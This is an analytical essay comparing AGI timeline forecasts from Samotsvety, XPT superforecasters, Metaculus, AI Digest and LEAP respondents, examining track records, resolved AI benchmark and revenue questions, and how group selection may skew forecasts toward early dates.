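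Since all three forecast with Samotsvety, their agreement with the group adds almost no evidence. The Metaculus crowd provides more independent evidence because Samotsvety's members are only a small part of it, though Metaculus users can read the group's forecasts.

Giving more weight to forecasters with better records made Metaculus's forecasts only slightly more accurate, even on short-range questions, where past scores ought to help most. The site used to publish a "Metaculus prediction" weighted this way alongside the community median, and Lifland compared the two in the same discussion. On yes-or-no questions, the weighted version had an average log score of 0.438 at resolution, against 0.426 for the community (higher is better). Averaged over the life of each question, the scores were 0.280 and 0.261. On questions about a number or a date, they were 2.19 and 2.12 at resolution.

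### Questions that resolve within a year

Samotsvety says its record "comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months". Lifland's INFER scores, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative published question by question, give a good idea of what those questions were like.

Twenty-five of his 36 scores on questions that ended between January 2022 and September 2023 were better than the crowd's, and his average advantage was 0.065. More than half of the net gain came from four questions about China: whether Chen Min'er would be on the Communist Party's Politburo Standing Committee, how many leading Chinese chipmakers would face new export controls, how much the United States would trade with China, and how many Americans would view China unfavourably.

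Seven of the 36 questions were about AI. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's list, they covered such things as the number of AI papers posted online in six months, the number of job advertisements requiring machine learning, and the share of news articles about AI that would discuss privacy and security. None was about what an AI system would be able to do. Lifland beat the crowd on four of the seven. This record shows skill in forecasting technology policy questions, which would be useful to a government department trying to predict next year's numbers, but it is weak evidence of whether he can predict when a machine will match a human being.

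Even longer-range questions often produced short-range scores. INFER asked how the share of highly cited American AI papers with Defense Department funding would change over three years, and scored the answer for 2021 separately. Splitting questions up like this gives forecasters quick feedback, but a record spanning several years may then contain very few forecasts made several years in advance.

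The superforecasters' title has the same limitation. They earned it over seasons of about nine months, usually with more than 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). Neither group has a scored record of forecasts made twenty years ahead, and hardly anyone else does either. Few scored public forecasts extend beyond about a year, according to *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, another post on the EA Forum.

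### Does the skill carry over to AGI?

The argument that forecasting skill carries over to new subjects starts from the finding that accuracy persists. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) cites a growing body of research in describing forecasting skill as a stable trait. It also reports that intelligence tests taken before a geopolitical tournament consistently predicted accuracy across two seasons. If skill were only knowledge of particular countries or leaders, general intelligence should matter less. Good forecasters seem to have habits that would help on any subject, such as weighing evidence on both sides and noticing when a number is absurd.

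A long-range forecast also depends on many short-range ones. To estimate when AGI will arrive, a forecaster needs some idea of how fast chips will improve next year, how much companies will spend and whether a war will interrupt supply. Someone who is regularly wrong about these things over twelve months is unlikely to be right about them over twenty years. Most company leaders and researchers who give dates for AGI have no published forecasting record at any range, so track records give little reason to prefer their dates.

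However, short-range questions reward abilities that may be of little use for forecasting AGI. One is quick updating. When scores depend on daily accuracy, forecasters do better by reading the news early and adjusting promptly, but this doesn't help someone estimate the chance of AGI in 2045. Another is expecting little to change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that individual forecasters in the XPT failed to beat either of two simple algorithms on the tournament's first 38 resolved questions. One algorithm assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend.

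The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster can do very well on such questions by expecting next year to resemble this one. AGI would be the largest exception to that rule in history. A forecaster who habitually discounts dramatic change could therefore have an excellent record and still predict AGI much too late. One who extends trends might predict it too early, if progress slows before AGI arrives.

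In his retrospective, Lifland found that his probabilities on yes-or-no questions were well calibrated or slightly underconfident, and almost all his forecasts below 5% or above 95% turned out right. But when he forecast a distribution over numbers or dates, the truth fell in the far tails too often, and he concluded that his tails were, on average, too short. An AGI timeline is a distribution over dates, so his record suggests treating its width with suspicion, even when the forecaster is very good at yes-or-no questions.

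One-year scores also cannot settle the dispute, because the two forecasts would score almost the same in any year without AGI. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, Samotsvety's 32% over 20 years works out at about 1.9% a year (1 − 0.68^(1/20) = 0.019), and the superforecasters' 13% by 2070 at about 0.3%. If forecasters are scored each year on whether AGI will arrive in the next twelve months, and it doesn't, their Brier scores are 0.019² and 0.003², or roughly 0.0004 and 0.00001. Even doubled to match INFER's 0-to-2 scale, the difference is only about a hundredth of Lifland's average advantage on a question there, so a person with either view of AGI could finish at the top of the same leaderboard. Both groups probably expect the yearly chance to rise, which makes the early years even less informative.

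Using the argument for carry-over to favour Samotsvety raises a further difficulty, because if short-range skill produces good judgment about AGI, it should do so for generalist superforecasters too. Yet the two groups gave probabilities that differed about fourfold on nearly the same question, so at least one group must have been badly wrong despite its record. The records are a good reason to take both groups more seriously than an unscored pundit, but they do not help to choose between familiarity and selection.

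Lifland thinks Samotsvety is more skilled than the superforecasters. He, Sempere and Yagudin held three of the top four places on INFER's leaderboard, above every superforecaster there. A few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, he gave a 55% chance that it would not, while the superforecasters gave 84%. He also thought they had been too confident that a wave of COVID-19 infections would stay small. Another commenter objected that it is easy to find cases where even an excellent group was wrong, and that a fair comparison needs questions chosen in advance. Lifland agreed and said he would like to see a tournament between the two groups. The leaderboard is his best evidence, but it compares three of the platform's most committed users with superforecasters who may have put in far less time.

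### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about risk in the XPT

The XPT allowed a more systematic test, because the same people had answered questions about both the near future and the end of the century. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. The tournament had 59 main questions, so the 172 presumably counts each target year separately. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the participants on those 38 and checked whether the more accurate ones held different views about long-run catastrophes.

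The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and found no consistent pattern in their views of the risks by 2100. It concluded that short-run accuracy so far gives only limited evidence about whose long-term risk estimates to trust most.

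This result is about risk, not directly about timelines. A person can expect AGI by 2035 and still think it will be safe. Samotsvety's September 2022 survey shows how much risk estimates can vary even when AGI is assumed to arrive by 2070. Eleven people who had read and discussed much the same material put the chance that AI would then cause an existential catastrophe at anywhere from 4% to 98%. Accuracy could therefore have no correlation with risk estimates and still correlate strongly with AGI dates.

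A correlation near zero also doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant to forecasts of risk. Thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of ability, and noise weakens correlations. If only a quarter of the variation in the scores reflected lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, because the noise multiplies it by the square root of 0.25. With 169 participants, 0.15 is barely distinguishable from zero. The participants were also similar in skill. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Such small differences in accuracy among participants may explain little about their forecasts of risk.

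The finding undermines the common inference that the people with the best recent scores must also have the best view of the distant future. Anyone who applies that inference to AGI dates is relying on a link that the XPT found no evidence of in a neighbouring subject.

### What a single outcome could show

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030, including the one about Nick Bostrom and AGI, to which the superforecasters gave 1%. Samotsvety gave 31% for the same year. It used a different test for AGI, but suppose two forecasters gave 1% and 31% for the same event.

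Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 31% chance and another gives it 1%. If the event happens, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 31 to 1. If it does not, the evidence favours the second by only about 1.4 to 1 (0.99 to 0.69). An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right would be 97% confident in the first forecaster if the event happened, and would still give that forecaster a 41% chance of being right if it did not.

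The evidence is lopsided because both forecasters expected the event not to happen, but the second nearly ruled it out. About ten independent events of this kind would all have to fail to happen to favour the second forecaster as strongly as a single success would favour the first. AGI by 2030 offers only one trial, so if it doesn't arrive by then, which both forecasters consider more likely, the result would do little to settle their disagreement.

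An early AGI would count heavily against the 1% forecast, but it would not show that Samotsvety's scored record was the right reason to trust its forecast. The Metaculus crowd gave about 29% by 2030, using a harder test for AGI. If both forecasts had been for the same event, its occurrence would favour Samotsvety's 31% over the crowd's 29% by only 1.07 to 1.

### How much weight others gave the record

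Two assessments from 2022 and 2023 put Samotsvety near the top. Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each published source was to be well calibrated on AGI timelines, then averaged their answers to get weights. Among judgment-based forecasts, Samotsvety received a weight of 0.40, the Metaculus community 0.23, Ajeya Cotra's personal forecast 0.17, Karnofsky's 0.12 and a survey of AI researchers 0.08.

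Epoch AI warned readers not to take the weights too literally. It also said the accuracy of Metaculus users on long-term AI questions was unclear "for obvious reasons", which is equally true of Samotsvety. The list contained no forecast from generalist superforecasters, so we can't tell from the ranking whose record Epoch AI's staff would have preferred. The two organisations were also friendly. Samotsvety called Epoch AI's staff colleagues, and Yagudin commented on the review.

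Samotsvety's weight made little difference to the result. Combining the five published forecasts for 2030 using Epoch AI's weights and the geometric mean of odds gives about 24%. Leaving Samotsvety out and rescaling the other weights gives about 21%.

For forecasts of existential risk from AI, Lifland ranked Samotsvety second and a superforecaster aggregate third, though he admitted he was biased about their relative quality. He ranked fourth the AI experts with good judgment who had not spent much time on such forecasts, but he was unsure and thought they might belong as high as second. A superforecaster who replied held a similar view, placing individual superforecasters somewhere between Metaculus and an ideal group that Samotsvety seemed close to. The same person pointed out that Samotsvety was less diverse than Metaculus or Good Judgment and combined forecasts more crudely.

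Lifland gave first place to individuals with great judgment who had spent a very long time on AI risk, and he named Cotra and Carlsmith. He cited no forecasting scores for either. So although he was at the top of INFER's leaderboard himself, he thought that long study by people with good judgment counted for more on this subject than his own team's scores.

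## How the groups did on AI questions that have been settled

If AI-focused forecasters give early dates because they understand the technology, people who know AI well should also have predicted its recent progress better than generalists did. Enough AI questions have resolved since 2022 to check this, but only indirectly. The available results compare superforecasters with AI specialists, or people who expect human-level AI soon with people who expect it later. None directly compares Samotsvety with the superforecasters, as Lifland wanted.

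### Four AI questions in the XPT

Three of the XPT's resolved AI questions were about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems researchers use to compare AI systems. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages. A fourth question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for high-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

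AI did better on all four than most participants had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcome. The last column is the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
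| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts gave the outcome a higher probability every time, but always below 50%, so they were also wrong, though by less. On other questions too, AI domain experts generally expected AI to reach capability benchmarks somewhat earlier than other participants did, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

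The same improvement in large language models led to all four outcomes, so anyone who foresaw it would have done well on the whole set. If the four count as one event, the evidence favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent. The Olympiad question also makes optimists look better than they should, because only fast progress could have settled it by now.

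### Why overall accuracy was nearly equal

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields across all 38 resolved questions. The experts' clear lead on AI had little effect on this average because only four of the questions were about AI.

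If we score each percentage in the table as a single yes-or-no forecast on the 0-to-1 Brier scale, where lower is better, the superforecasters average about 0.82 on the four AI questions and the experts about 0.58. Over all 38 questions, this large gap improves the experts' average by only 0.025 relative to the superforecasters'. The two groups would tie if the experts did 0.028 worse than the superforecasters on each of the other 34.

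The experts did worse on some of the other questions. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts overestimated its progress by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

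In 2022, the specialists in both fields expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, and they were closer to the truth about AI but further from it about climate. This weakens the explanation that the AI experts forecast better because they knew their subject, since their better forecasts could have come from enthusiasm for a field that then boomed. However, two climate questions are weak evidence for a general rule about specialists, and the AI experts may have had good reasons for their expectations that the climate experts lacked.

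The XPT also suggests that forecasters did not need deep knowledge to do well. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the algorithm that extended the current trend. Someone who knows how fast a benchmark score has been rising can apply that algorithm without understanding why it rises.

### An earlier contest on two of the same benchmarks

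In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks from the forecasting platform Hypermind. The best MMLU score in mid-2022 was 67.5%, well outside the forecasters' prediction intervals, according to Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*.

Steinhardt kept comparing forecasts until 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated progress the most. This fits the familiarity explanation quite well, because Steinhardt worked in the field and Todd had described Metaculus users as unusually interested in AI.

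*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, concludes from Steinhardt's work that experts underpredicted progress even more than the forecasters did. Both accounts could be true if Steinhardt was a better forecaster than most of his colleagues. A professor interested enough in forecasting to run a contest is not a typical expert, so his success doesn't show that machine learning researchers in general predicted the progress.

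Metaculus users have also overestimated AI progress. For one of the dates in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the community's median forecast was 76.3%, with a 50% chance of a score between 70.7% and 79.5%. The best score was 69.6%. If progress is usually faster than people expect, a crowd that leans towards fast progress will look accurate in most years, but this was an exception.

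### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest surveyed 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter, who were much closer to the subject than a typical superforecaster. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, reports that 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and that four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. HLMI means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a harder standard than most definitions of AGI. Three-quarters also gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

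They forecast the best scores that AI systems would reach by the end of 2025 on five benchmarks related to AI research:

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 matches human experts
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems
- Cybench has tasks from professional hacking competitions
- OSWorld tests everyday computer use
- FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems

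They also forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is their revenue over a recent period scaled up to a full year.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
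| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These are good forecasts by the standards of the XPT. The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, although the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems. The SWE-bench forecast was about seven points too high, and the Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close" when it believed the final score was 66.3%. It later corrected the score to 72.6%, which makes the forecast nearly 13 points too low.

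The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median forecast made afterwards was about 10% too high. These errors roughly cancelled out, so the combined median was within a percentage point of the actual result.

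Respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts seem to have made two mistakes. Some remarked that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, so they misjudged companies more than AI.

The biggest miss was on revenue, which was nearly twice the forecast. The forecast was too low partly because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2024) produced almost the same median, $15.7 billion, but from only seven forecasters.

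Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of these ranges should contain it. About 87% did for RE-Bench and SWE-bench, but only 58% did for revenue, so the group evidently judged its uncertainty about test scores better than its uncertainty about revenue. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which it did. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

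### Early and late dates within the same sample

The survey's most useful comparison for judging the two explanations is among its respondents. Nearly all of them followed AI, so their familiarity with it varied much less than it does between superforecasters and specialists, but their HLMI dates still differed. If people expect HLMI early because they see more clearly where the technology is heading, the respondents with the earliest dates should have made the best forecasts for 2025.

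On the AI research benchmarks, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. Their mean score was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the others (higher is better). The gap is tiny on a leaderboard that runs from about −6 to 2. If the groups did not really differ, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time.

The early group tended to predict higher benchmark scores, on FrontierMath for example, so their HLMI dates fit a general expectation of fast progress. That expectation helped them on Cybench, where the median forecast was too low, and hurt them on SWE-bench, where the median was too high. On FrontierMath, where the median was right, someone 15 points too high did about as badly as someone 15 points too low. When a group's medians are roughly right overall, its optimists and pessimists tend to score about the same.

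This result counts against a strong form of the familiarity explanation, in which expecting AGI soon is a sign of understanding AI. But it is little evidence about people who expect AGI much later. Only a tenth of respondents put HLMI after 2040, so the comparison is mostly between people who expected it within about five years and people who expected it within fifteen. A forecaster who expected it in 2060, the median XPT superforecaster's date for advanced AI, would have been an outlier in either group.

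Two well-known forecasters finished in the top 4% of the sample. Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors model Epoch AI had reviewed, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks near the top in forecasting contests, came fourteenth. This is mild evidence that people with forecasting skill and long study of AI do better than people who only follow AI news. The evidence would be stronger if someone had listed the well-known entrants in advance, because readers are less likely to hear about a famous forecaster who ranked low.

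### LEAP forecasts that events have overtaken

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, allows a more recent comparison between experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which is longer than most polls take but much less time than the XPT required.

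In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90%, the level that Murphy and colleagues call saturation. Superforecasters largely agreed with the experts across the first three surveys but expected slightly less progress overall. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*), so AI had passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than four years early.

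The AI Digest respondents had done much better on the same benchmark. Months before LEAP began, their median forecast was 40% by the end of 2025. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and thought he was more optimistic than most of its members, forecast only 32% by the end of 2026. The AI Digest group was probably much less eminent than LEAP's experts, but its members followed AI closely and most expected it to move fast. This suggests that seniority in AI or economics does not help with benchmark forecasts the way following AI closely does.

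AI also improved faster at coding than the typical expert expected. In a survey that ended on 20 December 2025, LEAP asked for forecasts of the best AI score on the "Hard" set of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030, far more than the median expert.

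The coding result is less precise than it sounds. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the Hard set contained just 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. Each problem was worth nearly seven points, so a forecast of 14% meant about two problems. The experts' forecasts were still much too low, but a single new model could easily produce a miss of that size on so small a test.

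Revenue has also grown faster than superforecasters expected. Todd reports that they forecast a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, and that the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. Epoch AI (2026) similarly reports that combined revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August. The superforecasters expected revenue to triple in a year, so they anticipated rapid growth but still underestimated it.

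Forecasters may also have underestimated AI's progress on unsolved mathematics. By 2025, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven famous Millennium Prize Problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but mathematicians have yet to validate it.

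Panellists who gave high chances often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Those who gave low chances mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate promotion. They pointed to how long the problems had gone unsolved and to a rule that at least two years must pass between publication and the award of a prize. If the OpenAI proof holds, forecasters who trusted Google DeepMind's claim will have done better than those who relied on the historical record, even though the proof came from a different company.

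### Todd's comparison of the groups

In October 2026 Todd compared the groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts had done better but were still too slow, and that company leaders had been a little too optimistic. He thought that anyone who expected what a leader promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

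Todd was also scoring his own forecasts. In March 2025 he argued in an article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype, so he has an interest in showing that most people underestimated the speed of AI progress. He also chose which questions to discuss. He does report his own failures, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by December 2027. He says that three of his five main LEAP forecasts fell within the ranges he had given and that two were much too slow.

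Most of Todd's figures are accurate, but several need qualifying. His FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025 agrees with Epoch AI's 40.7%. For LiveCodeBench Pro at the same date, he gives 53%, while the institute gives 33%. If the test still had 15 problems, 53% would mean eight solved instead of five, so he may be citing a later model than GPT-5.2. Both scores are well above the experts' forecast of 14% and Todd's of 23%, so the discrepancy doesn't affect his point.

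His claim about AI at work is weaker. Todd writes that most people expected workers to use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, and that the real figure was 5.7%. But LEAP had given its panellists a starting value of 2%, based on an early version of a research paper, so they were expecting use to double. The paper's later version implied a starting value of about 4.1% for November 2024. If the 5.7% comes from the same series as that revised value, use grew by about 40%, and the panellists overestimated the growth. Their forecast was too low because they started from the wrong number.

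Todd forecast revenue of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. He thinks this might prove too high, but he may be judging it too harshly. Epoch AI's figures show 3.5-fold revenue growth in seven or eight months. If growth continued at the same monthly rate, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would end the year at between about $195 billion and $255 billion.

His ranking of superforecasters below experts is clearly right for the XPT. It has much less support in LEAP, where the two groups' medians are usually close. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports medians of 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3.4 hours for experts on how long a software task AI could reliably complete by the end of 2026. Superforecasters were more optimistic than experts about drug discovery, expecting AI-discovered drugs to make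 up 45% of the sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

The LEAP checks also favor forecasters who predicted fast progress, because events in 2026 can show that a forecast for 2030 was too low but not that it was too high. The AI Digest survey is a fairer test because all its benchmark questions closed on the same date, regardless of the result. Its forecasts included both overestimates and underestimates.

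Todd also praises *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that Lifland co-wrote, as one of the most accurate forecasts. He cites its authors' own estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion. This is the closest thing to a recent result for Lifland, a founder of Samotsvety, and it supports his expectation of fast progress. But *AI 2027* described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast, so its accuracy is not a direct test of the probabilities they gave.

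Todd's account of his own errors offers some support for the familiarity explanation. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misunderstood how benchmark scores rise. While scores are low, steady progress tends to multiply them, so a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts improved as a result. The lessons were specific to AI, although they were about how to extend a trend.

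### Benchmarks as evidence about AGI

A forecaster could predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about AGI by decades. Epoch AI gives the example of a disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away, while Lifland's median at the time of the exchange was around 2031. Much of their disagreement is about what benchmark progress means. Erdil can expect scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is far off, because he considers benchmarks a poor guide to how close AI is to doing all human work.

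Two forecasters can get identical scores on benchmark questions and still disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Suppose both give the same answers to every benchmark question, including a 90% chance that AI will master the main research benchmarks by 2030. If that happens, one thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within a few years, and the other thinks 5%. Leaving aside routes to AGI that skip the benchmarks, their forecasts for AGI soon after 2030 would be 45% and 4.5%.

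Similarly, in the XPT, AI domain experts gave the four observed AI outcomes about 2.5 times as much probability as superforecasters did. Their probability that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070 was only about 1.5 times as high, at 20% against 13%. The experts expected better benchmark results than superforecasters did, but not much more economic impact from AI, which fits Erdil's view.

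Benchmark problems differ from real work in ways that favour AI. RE-Bench was meant to measure progress towards automating AI research, but Epoch AI notes that its tasks give clear feedback and seldom require working on several things at once. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many people. An AI that beats human experts on a self-contained, day-long problem may still be unable to run a research project.

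Mathematics offers some evidence for the other side. Todd gave a low chance to AI solving a famous open problem partly because he expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having original ideas. Many of LEAP's more sceptical panellists made the same argument about the Olympiad, which bright students can finish in an afternoon using known techniques. If OpenAI's proof turns out to be correct, that gap was smaller than they thought, and benchmark scores were a better guide to original work. But success in mathematics may be a poor guide to other kinds of work, because people can often check a proof step by step, which they can't do with a business plan or a hiring decision.

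Revenue may reflect usefulness better than benchmarks do, and it has grown faster than even the AI Digest respondents expected. This counts against the view that AI is becoming more impressive but probably not much more useful, though revenue can grow very fast while AI does only a narrow range of jobs. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and he reports that they were right. That result is consistent with Erdil's late dates and also with Lifland's early ones, because large effects might come only shortly before AGI.

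Forecasters have said which results would change their minds. For METR (2025), which measures what AI systems can do and created the RE-Bench benchmark, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI development would speed up threefold. Both groups considered AI beating humans on RE-Bench weak evidence of such a speed-up, since many already expected AI to master the benchmark by 2027. By the end of 2025 the best score was 1.13, above the human level of 1. Both groups would give more weight to AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. If that happened, the experts' median chance of a threefold speed-up would still rise to only 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%.

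## Signs of community selection in who joined and who answered

How people joined each group and came to answer the AGI question is more direct evidence on the selection explanation than benchmark scores are. A person inclined by temperament to expect AGI early may still forecast well, so the scores cannot show why someone has that expectation.

A group's forecast can skew towards early dates in three ways. Organisers may invite people who already expect AGI soon. Members who expect it soon may be more willing to answer a question about it. After joining, members may hear more arguments for early dates than against them. Samotsvety has commented on all three.

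### Invitation, self-selection and exposure

Samotsvety's founders chose newcomers partly for their scores, which have no obvious connection with views on AGI. But they also looked for sensible comments, and people tend to find a comment more sensible when they agree with it. Samotsvety says that social connections tilted the group towards EA, and those connections could also have brought in people who already expected AGI soon.

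Lifland does not seem to have picked people for agreeing with him, though. He expected "tons of skepticism" when the group discussed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, but nearly every member gave at least a 5% chance that such AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. Those answers would hardly have surprised him if he had chosen people who shared his view. However, the members had just read a report that argues for the danger, which may partly explain their estimates.

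Self-selection can change a group's median even if the organizers don't choose people for their views. If 40% of a population expect AGI by 2045 and are twice as likely as the rest to answer a survey about it, they will make up 57% of the respondents. The survey's median will then be 2045 or earlier, although most of the population expects a later date.

Samotsvety warned in January 2023 that members who found AI important or interesting might have been more likely to take part. Since nearly the same people had forecast the previous September, self-selection is unlikely to explain why the forecasts rose between the two rounds, but it could have affected both rounds equally.

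A rough calculation limits how much the missing answers could have changed Samotsvety's forecast. Suppose the group had sixteen members in September 2022, the number it has since profiled, and that the five who did not answer would each have given a 10% chance of AGI within 20 years, the lowest answer anyone gave. Pooling all sixteen forecasts by the geometric mean of odds gives about 23%, down from 32%. Even then, the group's probability of AGI by 2042 would have been higher than the XPT superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2070.

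Exposure to a skewed set of arguments is harder to detect, because someone can respond reasonably to every argument they hear and still end up far off. Suppose there are five arguments that should each double the odds of early AGI and five that should each halve them. A person who starts at 10% and hears all ten ends at 10%. If they hear all five arguments for early AGI but only two against, their odds rise eightfold and they end at 47%.

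Samotsvety's members had discussed this problem before they raised their forecasts in January 2023. Yagudin, one of the founders, said in 2022 that a survey of researchers in natural-language processing had surprised him and moved him somewhat towards later dates. Only 17% of those researchers agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve any important problem in their field.

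Exposure overlaps with familiarity, since both change people's forecasts through what they learn about AI. A group's early AGI dates reflect knowledge if the arguments it hears are a fair sample of the good ones. But if friends and colleagues mainly pass on the arguments they find persuasive, the group may be well read and still biased.

### The members who came from outside EA

Lifland calculated a separate Samotsvety forecast for the five members who had not been highly engaged in EA before joining, to reduce concerns about in-group bias. This forecast is the most direct test of whether recruiting through EA made the group's dates early. Most of the five had barely engaged with EA, and one shared its outlook without being involved.

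The five gave AGI a 26% chance within 20 years, compared with 32% for all eleven. But the larger group includes the five, so this comparison understates how far they differed from the other six. Samotsvety pools forecasts by averaging log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which makes it possible to estimate what the other six thought. If L₁₁, L₅ and L₆ are the average log odds for all eleven, the five and the six, then

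L₆ = (11 × L₁₁ − 5 × L₅) / 6.

For AGI within 20 years, L₁₁ is −0.754 and L₅ is −1.046, so L₆ is about −0.51. This means odds of 0.60, or a probability of just over 37%. The same calculation for the other questions gives the last column below.

| Question | All eleven | Five from outside EA | Other six (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 37% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 69% |
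| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 76% |
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 53% |

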